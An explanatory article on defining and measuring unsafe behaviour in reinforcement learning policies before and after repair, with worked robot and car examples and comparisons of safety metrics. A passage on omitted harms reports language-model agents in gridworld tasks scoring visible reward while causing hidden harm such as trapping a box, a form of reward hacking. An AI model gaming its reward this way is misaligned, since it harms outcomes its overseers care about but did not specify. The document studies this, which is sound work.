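# Measuring the safety of reinforcement learning policies before and after repair

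## What is a reinforcement learning policy, and how is one repaired?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, controllers for robots and vehicles, and large language models in the later stages of their training. The result is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation the agent can meet. A policy can earn high reward and still do harm, and developers who discover this often prefer to change the finished policy rather than train a new one. Repair means any change to a trained policy, or to the actions open to it, that aims to reduce unsafe behaviour. Measuring a repair means comparing that behaviour before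 and after, which is difficult because a change that removes one failure can produce another elsewhere.

### A cleaning robot

Suppose a battery-powered robot cleans the rooms of a small office. Its state consists of the room it is in, the charge it has left and the list of rooms that are still dirty. Its actions are to move to a neighbouring room, to clean, and to dock and recharge. The same action can have different results. Moving one room usually uses one unit of charge, but one time in ten the wheels drag on the carpet and the move uses two. If the robot is in room 3 with five units, the action "move to room 2" leads to room 2 with four units with probability 0.9, and to room 2 with three units with probability 0.1. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is called a transition probability and is written P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current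 state and action, not on how the robot got there, which makes the problem a Markov decision process.

The reward might be 10 points for each room cleaned. An episode is one run of the policy from a start state, such as full charge at the dock or half charge in the far room, until all the rooms are clean or something has gone wrong. The return of an episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which is the average return over episodes. The same terms apply to a language model, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward is often a score for the finished answer.

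In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained a cleaning robot like this in simulation. Episodes ended when the robot collided with something, ran out of energy or cleaned a room that was already clean. The trained policy, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, earned an average reward of 67.8 over 100 episodes. That average does not show how many episodes ended because the robot ran out of energy.

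### Why high reward does not guarantee safety

The policy with the highest expected return can still be unsafe. For example, the robot might be in a dirty room with little charge left. If it docks at once, it will earn 20 points over the rest of the episode. If it cleans first, it earns 10 points immediately, but there is a one in ten chance that the battery dies on the way to the dock, which ends the episode with a penalty of 50. Without discounting, cleaning first has an expected return of 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 23. This is more than 20, so the policy with the highest return cleans first and strands the robot in a tenth of such cases.

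With a penalty of 100, cleaning first is worth only 18, so the robot no longer chooses it. But if the risk is one in a hundred, the same penalty makes cleaning first worth 10 + 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 28.8, and the robot chooses it again. Heavier penalties lower the highest risk worth taking, but never to zero, and a very heavy one can make it best never to leave the dock.

The reward may also leave out a hazard (one named kind of harm). If nothing penalises parking in front of the fire door, the robot will park there whenever it is convenient. Training also only approximates the best policy, and a network can choose badly in states that the agent rarely visited while it learned. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, observe that policies designed to accumulate reward often fail safety specifications. Cascioli, Jain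 and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, describe reward as a proxy for what the user wants, which is the best policy among the safe ones. Finding that policy exactly is often too large a problem, so the user trains on average reward with a penalty for failures, which makes safety one term in the sum rather than a hard limit.

### Repair after training and safe training

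Safe training, which is closely related to repair, tries to keep the agent from doing harm while it is still learning. It is naturally measured by counting violations, the events in an episode that break the stated safety requirement, from the first step of learning onwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), for instance, reports the running total of violations over 500,000 steps. That total matters a great deal when the agent learns in the real world. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, give the example of a powered lower-leg prosthesis, where the wearer takes part in all the trial and error.

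Repair starts from a finished policy. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, assume that unsafe behaviour is tolerable during training but not in deployment. This is reasonable when training takes place in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. The comparison then covers only the finished original and repaired policies, not any crashes that happen while producing them. The distinction between training and deployment is less clear if the repair needs new trials on a real machine, because those trials can also do harm.

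### Three kinds of repair

The lightest intervention leaves the network unchanged and replaces the action it chooses in certain states. Gross and Spieker did this for their cleaning robot by having a language model propose alternative actions, and compared its proposals with a simple baseline, the policy's second choice. They found the method highly sensitive to how they described the environment. The language model proposed replacements that helped the robot avoid running out of energy when it worked from a plain description, but its results were poor when it worked from a formal model written in code.

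Replacement can also happen continuously while the policy runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield, a module that checks each proposed action and changes or rejects unsafe ones before they reach the environment. *MORTAR* (2024) uses a trained predictor to flag unsafe actions and shifts each flagged action in up to three small steps. The protection is limited by the predictor's accuracy, which ranged from 83 to 92 per cent over five robot tasks for policies trained with one common algorithm.

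This kind of repair can come too late. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) that the action that caused the harm may lie many steps before it. A car that approaches an obstacle too fast will hit it whatever the driver does in the last second. Similarly, a rule that sends the cleaning robot to the dock at one unit of charge is useless if the dock is three rooms away.

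Retraining on examples of safe behaviour can also correct actions taken before a violation begins. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with adaptive cruise control, in which a car must always stay more than 5 units of distance behind the car it follows. The method runs the controller and looks for periods when the gap is too small. It then searches for a replacement segment of the control signal, starting no later than the violation, that keeps the gap as safe as possible while changing the controller's output as little as possible. In the example, the correction is to brake earlier. The system runs again with the replacement, the search repeats for any remaining violation, and the corrected run is added to the data used to retrain the controller. Other methods find safe runs by fuzzing, which tries many varied sequences of actions.

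However, training on a few corrected runs can alter a network's behaviour everywhere. Kresse and colleagues measured this on cruise control by fine-tuning controllers on failing regions, along with safe examples from the original controller to limit side effects. The resulting controllers passed formal verification, but fine-tuning had changed the action in about 97 per cent of the cells into which the controllers divide their states. Their own method, which assigns new actions to selected cells, obtained the same certificate with changes in about 8 per cent. A changed action need not be worse, but it may invalidate tests of that behaviour done before the repair.

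A developer can also edit the network's parameters under explicit constraints. Majd and colleagues did this for a simulated robot that navigates a hospital. Its original policy was trained to imitate a human using a joystick, not by reinforcement learning, but the repair does not depend on how the policy was trained. A second model predicts from the robot's range sensors whether a collision is imminent. The repair searches for parameters that keep the policy's outputs close to the original ones, subject to the constraint that the second model predicts no collision. It penalizes each violation and increases the penalty each round until every training example satisfies the constraint.

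The repair was quick, and over 200 test runs it raised the share of safe samples from 74.4 to 97.8 per cent and the share of runs that reached the goal from 68.7 to 98.1 per cent. Majd and colleagues also trained policies with two safe-training methods. After three hours of training in simulation, these policies kept 97.2 to 99.8 per cent of samples safe but reached the goal in fewer than four out of five runs. They needed 18 hours or more of training to reach it in over 90 per cent of runs. The repair's guarantee covers only the training examples, so it does not cover the 2.2 per cent of test samples that were still unsafe. Cascioli and colleagues apply constrained editing to a different type of model, the tree ensemble.

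### The counterexample-guided loop

All of these methods need failures to work on, and somebody has to find them. Counterexample-guided repair joins the finding and the removing in a single procedure. A counterexample is a start state, or a whole episode, that shows the policy breaking the requirement. For the cleaning robot the loop goes like this:

1. Search for a counterexample. The search finds, say, that the robot strands itself when it starts in the far room with four units of charge.
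2. Add that start state to a list.
3. Change the policy until it behaves safely from every start state on the list, at the smallest possible cost in performance.
4. Search again with the changed policy. If a new counterexample turns up, return to step 2. If none does, stop.

The loop never removes entries from the list. Without the old entries, the change that saves the robot in the far room could undo the change that saved it in the corridor one round earlier, and the loop could alternate between the two indefinitely.

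Much of the work on this loop concerns networks that make a single decision, such as image classifiers, where a counterexample is one input with one wrong output. A stranded robot results from many actions and some bad luck, and usually no simple formula connects the network's parameters to the outcome. Boetius and Leue therefore use a safety critic, a second network that estimates how safe the policy's behaviour is. Their algorithm repairs the policy and the critic together by gradient-based constrained optimisation, which adjusts parameters in small steps to improve an objective while respecting the constraints. If the critic is wrong about some state, it can rate a policy as safe there even though the policy fails in the environment, so the method relies heavily on the next search to find such failures.

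Boetius and Leue proposed the algorithm but left testing it to future work, and no test appears to have been published since. The evidence that such loops work on policies that act over many steps comes from related designs. In one of these, by Cascioli and colleagues, the loop collects faults, which are single actions after which safety can no longer be guaranteed. It made policies safer in nearly all of 13 planning domains.

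### Falsifiers, verifiers and loops that never end

The search in steps 1 and 4 can use either a falsifier or a verifier, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) define precisely in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A falsifier reports only genuine counterexamples but may miss some. A simple one runs the robot from a thousand random start states. A verifier, if it finishes, finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finishes without finding one, the policy is proven safe. Falsifiers are much faster. In experiments on an image classifier, Boetius, Leue and Sutter ran a falsifier until it found no more counterexamples, then called a verifier. This could speed up the repair considerably, but the verifier often found more counterexamples, which took several more rounds of repair to remove.

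A controller can pass many tests without being proven safe. In a study by Kresse and colleagues, the controller of a simulated car produced no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled episodes, but a formal analysis could not certify it and found a possible violation after three time steps. The analysis deliberately overestimates the set of states the car could reach so that it misses none, and can therefore raise false alarms. Kresse and colleagues do not establish whether the possible violation was real. Changing the controller's action in 39 cells was enough to obtain the certificate.

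Even with a verifier, the repair loop may run forever. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a model that has a single parameter θ. For an input x between 0 and 1, the model outputs θ − x, which must never fall below zero, and the repair keeps θ as close to zero as it can. The correct answer is θ = 1. Suppose the verifier can return any counterexample, and it starts with x = 1/6. The repair raises θ to 1/6, just enough to remove that failure. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, and θ rises to each value in turn, in ever smaller steps that never pass 1/2. Each round removes a real failure, but every input above 1/2 stays unsafe. If the verifier had returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, the first repair would have set θ to 1 and made every input safe.

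If the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the repair loop is guaranteed to end for some simple models, such as linear regression and single neurons under linear requirements, but not for neural networks with unbounded inputs. For networks with bounded inputs, the usual case in practice, Boetius, Leue and Sutter could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends. In their experiments it mostly did, even with verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample, and they list why as an open problem. Termination is easier to guarantee when there are finitely many possibilities. The loop of Cascioli and colleagues must end, given unlimited time and memory, if the state space is finite and a safe policy exists. The procedure of Kresse and colleagues ends if the state space is divided into finitely many parts, though its answer may be "unknown".

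In practice, developers often stop repairing a policy when time runs out or the falsifier finds no more failures. The policy then passes every test on the list, because the loop changed it until it did. Those passes are weak evidence of how it behaves from start states that were never on the list, and even a verifier's proof covers only the harms that the requirement specifies. A comparison of the policy before and after repair therefore has to determine whether the repaired policy does less harm of every relevant kind than the original and can still do its job. It has to do so for the situations the policy will actually meet, including those that played no part in the repair.

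## What counts as unsafe behaviour?

Counting unsafe behaviour requires a definition of it, and researchers have proposed several. Some definitions concern the harm itself, others concern the decision that made the harm unavoidable, and one of the most popular concerns an average over many episodes. The choice of definition can affect when a policy counts as having gone wrong in an episode, and even whether it does.

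A self-driving car is approaching a parked lorry at 20 metres per second. Once a second, its policy either holds the speed or brakes. Braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second, and the car travels at the new speed until the next decision. The car cannot steer around the lorry, and it crashes if the gap between them falls below zero.

| Second | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
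| 0 | 100 | 20 | hold |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | hold |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | hold |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | hold |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | brake |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | brake |
| 6 | −5 (crash) | 10 | none |

### Failure states, the unsafe region and faults

The simplest definition uses a list of failure states, in which the harm has already happened. An episode is unsafe if it enters one of them, as the car does at second 6. This is easy to check, but by then the policy has been unable to change the outcome for some time.

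In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) call a state unsafe if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid the failure states. These states form the unsafe region, which includes the failure states and also states in which nothing bad has happened yet. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres to stop. It has 40 metres left at second 3 but only 20 at second 4, so it enters the unsafe region at second 4.

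A fault is an action, taken in a safe state, that can lead into the unsafe region. Here the fault is holding the speed at second 3, because a car that brakes at that point stops 10 metres short of the lorry. Braking at seconds 4 and 5 is not a fault, since no other action would have prevented the crash. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) calls an action that makes the harm unavoidable a catastrophic mistake. Most other decisions in an unsafe episode may be fine. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of a policy that stops at a red light 17 times before it decides to drive too fast.

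To find the unsafe region, one can work backwards from the failure states. Give each failure state the value V = 1 and every other state the value 0, then update the values repeatedly:

V(s) ← minₐ maxₛ′ V(s′)

Here a ranges over the actions available in state s, and s′ over the possible results of each action. The maximum makes an action bad if any of its results is bad, and the minimum makes a state bad only if all its actions are. In the car's state at second 5, both actions lead to a crash, so its value becomes 1 in the first round. At second 4, braking leads to that state, and holding the speed brings the car right up to the lorry at 20 metres per second, so the value becomes 1 in the second round. At second 3, the value stays at 0 because braking still prevents a crash. Once the values stop changing, the states with value 1 are the unsafe region.

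The same calculation can evaluate a single policy by using only the action that policy chooses in each state. The value is 1 from second 0, because this policy goes on to crash. Until second 3, the car is therefore in a safe state but following an unsafe policy, which is the situation a repair can improve.

The calculation needs a model of every possible result of every action, and it can be slow. Schmalz and Jain found that working backwards from all the failure states was unusable in practice because there were too many unsafe states. Their faster algorithm starts from a given policy and changes it as little as possible whenever it finds an unsafe state.

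An alternative that takes less computation is to look only a short way ahead. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot policies that take images and written instructions, counts an action as unsafe if it breaks a constraint during the five control steps it lasts. According to the study, this does not show whether a robot that kept choosing actions that pass the check would stay safe. In the car example, a two-second look-ahead would miss the fault at second 3, because the crash comes three seconds later. It would flag the braking at second 4 as unsafe, even though braking was the best action left.

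### Rules about order and timing

Some harms depend on what happened earlier. A kitchen robot can safely touch a clean bowl unless it has handled raw meat and not been sanitized since. Linear temporal logic can express such requirements, using operators for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" (○) and "until" (U). *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) uses it to test policies for robot arms. One of its rules is □(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased)), meaning that whenever the robot holds an object, its grip must stay stable until it lets go. A monitor, a small program that stores only as much of the past as the rule requires, reads the episode step by step and records when the robot breaks the rule.

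A timing rule for the car might be □(Near → (Brake ∨ ○Brake)), where Near means that the gap is at most 80 metres and ∨ means "or". The gap reaches 80 metres at second 1, so the car must brake at second 1 or second 2. It doesn't brake at either time, so it violates the rule at second 2. At that point, one second before the fault, the car could still have stopped with 30 metres to spare. A rule that is stricter than physical safety requires gives a margin for error, but it also results in violations that endanger nobody.

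It can be hard to say when a rule containing "eventually" was broken. If every object the robot releases must eventually settle, an object that is still rolling does not break the rule until the episode ends, because it could settle at the next step. Such a rule needs a deadline if the time of the violation matters.

After the first violation, a simple monitor also cannot detect whether the grip recovers or slips again. Huang and colleagues therefore add a recovery condition that resets the monitor, so that it can record repeated violations and how long each one lasts. They found that robots could complete a task but break safety rules on the way, which a check of only the finished task would have missed.

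### Distance from violation

Yes-or-no definitions treat a car that stops a centimetre from a lorry the same as one that stops 30 metres away, whereas a satisfaction function measures the difference. Boetius and Leue define this function in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*. It gives each state s a number g(s) that is zero or more exactly when the state meets the requirement. The safety value of an episode is the lowest g(s) among its states, and a start state is a counterexample if the episode that begins there has a negative safety value.

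If the car must stay at least 10 metres from the lorry, then g is the gap minus 10. It falls from 90 at the start to 10 at second 4 and −5 at second 5, so the violation comes one second before the crash. If g is instead the gap minus the distance needed to stop, it is 10 at second 3 and −10 at second 4, so the violation comes a second earlier even though the car behaves the same way.

The safety value is useful to a repair algorithm because it shows whether a small change to the policy has brought the car closer to safety. It is less useful as a measure of harm. It is a minimum, so a moment at −5 counts the same as a minute at −5. Its scale also depends on the hazard, so being five metres too close to a lorry cannot be compared directly with having a battery charge five units too low.

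### Cost budgets

The definitions so far can all identify a violation within a single episode. A constrained Markov decision process instead limits an average over episodes. At each step t the environment assigns a cost cₜ, separate from the reward, and the policy must maximise its expected return subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ

where E is the average over episodes, γ is the discount factor and ξ is the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this definition to the similarity between the cost sum and the return. Because the two have the same form, an algorithm can add the cost to the reward as a penalty and adjust the size of the penalty until the policy meets the budget.

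Suppose the car incurs a cost of 1 for every second with a gap under 50 metres, without discounting, and the budget is an average of 0.1 per episode. The crash episode costs 4, for seconds 3 to 6. If it is the only costly episode in a hundred, the average is 0.04, so the policy is within its budget and the crash does not count as a violation. A stricter definition requires every episode to stay within the budget. If that budget were 2, the running total would exceed it at second 5.

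A cost budget can also limit the probability of a violation. If every step in a failure state has a cost of 1, again without discounting, the expected cost of an episode is the expected number of such steps. The probability that an episode contains at least one such step is never greater than this number, so a budget of 0.01 keeps the probability at or below 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to turn a limit on probability into a cost constraint, but notes that the two are not equivalent. A policy that fails in one episode in a hundred and stays in the failure state for 50 steps has a violation probability of exactly 0.01, but its expected cost is 0.5, which is 50 times the budget.

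Discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the cost sum, so a policy can crash late in most of its episodes and still meet a budget of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that a tighter budget can restore the guarantee, but the policy becomes more cautious.

### Should any violations be allowed?

A hard constraint allows no violations. It can be written as a cost budget of zero if costs are never negative. For example, *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines cost so that an episode's total is zero exactly when no state breaks the safety rule. Researchers disagree about whether the budget should ever be more than zero.

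The main argument for a hard constraint is that a policy trained for reward will use any violation budget above zero wherever violations increase reward the most. If running one red light in a thousand saves time and fits the budget, the best policy runs it. Cascioli and colleagues have in mind a user who accepts only safe policies. For that user, every fault needs fixing, however well the policy performs otherwise.

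Stricter safety constraints do not always reduce performance. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) describes an agent that learns which actions are unsafe from a signal that indicates only whether damage occurred. In a simulated control task, it always reached the goal, while a standard agent reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 50,000 training episodes. This result comes from a single task, however, and Wachi and colleagues say that stricter constraints usually mean lower reward.

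The best argument for a budget is that a perfectly safe policy may not exist. On an icy road, braking may fail to slow the car. The unsafe region depends on which results are possible, not on how likely they are, so even a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into a lorry can make every state on the road unsafe. Suppose one policy drives fast on the ice and crashes on one trip in ten, while another drives slowly and crashes on one in ten thousand. Both break the hard constraint, but neither commits a fault, because a fault has to begin in a safe state. A repair that turned the first policy into the second would prevent nearly all the crashes, but neither test would show an improvement. With a cost of 1 per crash, the expected cost per trip would fall from 0.1 to 0.0001.

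Cascioli and colleagues suggest keeping the hard constraint wherever safety is possible. They observe that nobody can guarantee safe driving on ice, but the car should still not run red lights. This works only if each hazard has its own failure condition. If a single condition covers both crashes and red lights, a car waiting at an icy junction is already in the unsafe region, because another car might slide into it, so running the red light doesn't count as a fault. If red lights have a separate condition, running the light is a fault, because the car could have stayed where it was.

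They also suggest allowing a small failure probability B. A fault would then be an action after which no policy can keep the failure probability within B. They leave finding such faults, which is harder, to future work. Of their 13 test domains, 12 had a safe policy, so the results are weak evidence about problems like the icy road. For those problems, combining a hard constraint on avoidable hazards with a limit on the probability of the rest seems more sensible than using either alone.

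### Harms that the specification omits

A safety requirement, like a reward, can leave out a hazard. If a robot breaks a vase while moving a box and the requirement does not mention the vase, the results show no violation. Researchers call such harms side effects. Lists of hazards can help prevent omissions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists injury and damage, as well as steps done in the wrong order, instructions with missing constraints, and states from which the task can no longer recover.

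Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, used small simulated worlds to study harms that a reward function omits. Each world has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which also reflects what the designer wants. In the side-effects task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a longer route pushes it to a place from which the agent could move it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Two standard learning agents did well on visible reward across the suite but poorly on the hidden functions in tasks like this one. Leike and colleagues expected this because the agents had no mechanism for avoiding harms that their reward did not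 penalise.

The performance function rewards completing the task as well as avoiding harm, so it does not measure safety alone. An agent that stands still for the maximum of 100 steps does no harm but scores −100, far less than one that jams the box in the corner and reaches the goal. A higher score after a repair could mean that the agent does less harm, or only that it reaches the goal more often.

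Each performance function also fits only one environment. A more general approach penalizes any difference between what happens and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Leike and colleagues warned that if doing nothing has a bad outcome, the agent may avoid the task, or complete it and then undo its work to restore that outcome.

Later measures penalize actions that remove options, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts. Relative reachability penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach, such as trapping the box. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalizes actions that greatly change its ability to achieve them. The idea is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also affects the ones the designer forgot. *Calibrating Conservatism* adjusts the strength of this penalty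 during operation, instead of keeping it fixed, to guarantee a limit on the violation rate. None of these measures covers every omitted harm, because some harmful actions, such as reading a private letter aloud, leave nearly all of a robot's options open.

Much newer systems still have difficulty with the original tasks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the tasks to text and gave them to four language models without telling the models the goal or the safety requirement. In the box task, average visible reward exceeded average hidden performance by 6.4 points for GPT-5-mini and by 9.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with the other two models in between. If the penalties are those of 2017, the maximum penalty per episode is 10 points, so GPT-5-mini must have left the box stuck in at least 64 per cent of its episodes and Qwen3-235B-Thinking in at least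 95 per cent. Çağatan and Zhao, however, do not consider the gap large.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in other tasks from the suite, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened. High hidden scores could also be accidental. In a task about accepting shutdown, one model scored well because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect and walked into it.

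An agent can learn about an omitted harm if something signals it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests this in five of the gridworlds, where agents must work out unstated requirements from experience. Someone has to recognize the danger to provide the signal. The designer of an artificial environment can do this, having put the danger there, but a real office has no hidden performance function to consult. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses this advantage of artificial environments to measure exactly how much a mitigation reduces a known gap between the reward and the true objective.

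Outside such environments, evaluators can compare the final state of the world with the state that the task should have produced. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) does this for language-model agents in a simulated workplace with a calendar, an inbox and other databases. An email to the wrong person counts as a harmful side effect even though no rule mentions that person. This method catches many harms that nobody listed, but it misses those that never change a database and those that the agent reverses before the end.

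### Why the definition must come before the repair

Suppose a repair makes the car brake one second earlier, at second 3. The car now stops 10 metres behind the lorry. It never enters a failure state or the unsafe region, commits no fault, and keeps the required distance. But it still breaks the timing rule at second 2.

The repair even raises the cost. The original episode cost 4 because the crash ended it, whereas the repaired car waits behind the lorry and incurs a cost of 1 per second until the episode ends. If the episode ends at second 20, the total is 18. Counting cost only while the car is moving would make both episodes cost 4. A developer who chose the definition after seeing these numbers could report that the repair had eliminated the violation, changed nothing or more than quadrupled the cost.

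The choice of what counts as unsafe also matters for real systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) tested twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them consistently. A developer therefore needs to decide before the repair which hazards to include, what event counts as a violation for each, and whether any violations are acceptable.

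If a definition turns out to be wrong, or a new hazard comes to light after the repair, the developer can correct the definition but has to apply the new one to the original policy as well. Styles and Miller corrected errors in their benchmark, including a task that marked an agent wrong for correctly refusing to schedule a meeting after working hours. GPT-4 completed 49 per cent of tasks on the old version and 57 per cent on the corrected one, although the model had not changed. They also report that harmful side effects fell from 26 per cent of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The first figure comes from the old version of the benchmark and the second from the corrected one, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

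## How are violations counted, and can the choice of metric change the verdict?

Once a developer has defined a violation, they can test the policy and record which episodes contain one. A metric turns this record into a number to compare before and after a repair. Every metric leaves something out, such as how bad the violations were, how long they lasted or how often the policy was in danger. As a result, the choice between two reasonable metrics can change which of two policies appears safer.

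### One test, seven metrics

Suppose policies A and B each complete 100 episodes of 200 steps. An unsafe step has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Policy A has one unsafe step in each of ten episodes, and policy B has 20 unsafe steps in a single episode. In the formulas below, N is the number of episodes, T the total number of steps, K the number of episodes with at least one violation, U the number of unsafe steps, and Cᵢ the total cost of episode i.

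| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate per episode | K / N | 10% | 1% |
| Violation rate per step | U / T | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Duration (unsafe steps per violating episode) | U / K | 1 | 20 |
| Severity (cost per unsafe step) | ΣCᵢ / U | 1 | 1 |
| Mean episode cost | ΣCᵢ / N | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | max Cᵢ | 1 | 20 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | sum of the m highest Cᵢ, divided by m = 0.05N | 1 | 4 |

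Policy B has the lower violation rate per episode, but A does at least as well on every other metric. If B were a repaired version of A, the developer could truthfully report that the repair had cut the violation rate by 90 per cent, or that it had doubled the mean cost. A check against a cost budget of 0.5 per episode would show no difference, because both policies would pass.

The mean episode cost is the violation rate per episode multiplied by the duration and severity of the violations. For A this is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and for B it is 0.01 × 20 × 1 = 0.2. A repair can therefore lower the mean by making violations rarer, shorter or milder, and the mean alone does not show which. If B's cost came from one violent crash instead of 20 slightly unsafe steps, the duration would be 1 and the severity 20. B's mean cost would stay the same, but its violation rate per step would fall to 0.005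 per cent, well below A's.

The last metric in the table, the conditional value at risk at 5 per cent, averages the five most costly episodes, which for B are one of cost 20 and four of cost zero. The result depends on the chosen share. The worst 1 per cent gives 1 for A and 20 for B, the worst 10 per cent gives 1 and 2, and the worst 100 per cent is the mean. The worst case depends on a single episode and tends to rise as the test gets longer, so it is unfair to compare the worst of 100 episodes before a repair with the worst of 1,000 after it. An average over the tail is steadier, but it still uses few episodes and has a wide confidence interval when violations are rare.

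The best metric depends on what the costs represent. If any contact with the hazard is fatal, the violation rate per episode is the right measure, and the 20 unsafe steps are no worse than one. If harm adds up, as with wear on a machine, the mean cost is better. In many cases, however, the costs are somebody's judgement of how bad one harm is compared with another. Policy A has the lower mean only if B's bad episode has a cost above 10, so a developer who rates that episode at 8 would reach the opposite verdict from the same events.

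### What an average cost can hide

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark of simulated robots with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They run each finished policy for 128 episodes and call it safe if its mean episode cost is below a budget of 25. A policy could therefore pass with no cost in three-quarters of its episodes and an average cost of 99 in the rest.

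A cost of 25 also means different things in different tasks. In one, the robot incurs a fixed cost for every step above a speed limit, no matter how far it exceeds the limit. In another, the cost grows with how deep the robot's feet go into a hazard zone. The first cost measures only duration, while the second mixes duration with severity. So the budget can be used to compare two policies on one task, but not to decide which of two tasks is more dangerous.

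An improvement can look larger or smaller depending on the metric. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method reduced violation rates by up to 74 per cent, the size of violations by up to 89 per cent and average costs by up to 67 per cent. Each figure is the largest reduction for that metric, so the three may come from different tasks.

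### Rates per opportunity

All the metrics so far depend on how often the policy gets into situations where it could do harm. Suppose a robot picks up a cup in each of 100 episodes and drops five. A second robot usually freezes before it reaches the cup, so it picks up only ten cups in 100 episodes and drops two. The second robot has a lower violation rate per episode, 2 per cent against 5 per cent, but it drops 20 per cent of the cups it picks up, which is four times the first robot's rate.

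*SAFEMANIP*, a benchmark for robot arms by Huang and colleagues, divides violations by triggers. A trigger is an event that brings a safety rule into force. A grasp, for example, triggers the rule about a stable grip. For a rule φ with N_φ triggers, V_φ violations and U_φ unsafe steps, the two main metrics are V_φ / N_φ, the violations per trigger, and U_φ / N_φ, the unsafe time per trigger. The first is not always a probability, because one contact with raw food can lead to several violations before the robot is sanitized. The policies averaged between 1.15 and 1.96 such violations per trigger.

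Violations per trigger ranked seven robot policies in the same order as violation rates per episode, but the change of metric did reorder the hazards. In the larger of the two sets of tasks, collisions were the most common violation, but the robots also triggered the collision rule 8 to 19 times per episode. They triggered another rule, that a released object must settle, only about twice per episode, and broke it about as often per trigger as the collision rule. Contamination violations lasted longest. A developer deciding which hazard to repair first could therefore get three different answers from the same test.

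Rates per trigger also help to compare tasks of different lengths. The share of episodes with a violation rose from 12 per cent on the shortest tasks to 60 per cent on the longest, partly because longer tasks contain more triggers. But violations per trigger also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075.

Counting triggers, or chances to break a rule, separately from violations is particularly useful when a policy changes. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of one robot model that differed only in their training. From the weakest version to the strongest, the share of tasks completed rose from 17.8 to 54.7 per cent, while violations and triggers both fell by 26 per cent. Violations per trigger stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 for all three versions. They conclude that the model had fewer chances to break the rules but was no better at keeping them.

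This conclusion may be too harsh. A collision trigger is an unintended contact, which a safe robot would avoid. Training on demonstrations of the test tasks halved the number of collision triggers, but a rate per trigger doesn't reflect this reduction. The overall rate also hides changes in individual hazards. Violations per trigger fell from 0.044 to 0.025 for grip stability and rose from 0.038 to 0.082 for containment (getting a moved object or liquid into its container). These changes hardly affected the overall rate because two other categories, with steady rates, accounted for 88 per cent of all triggers.

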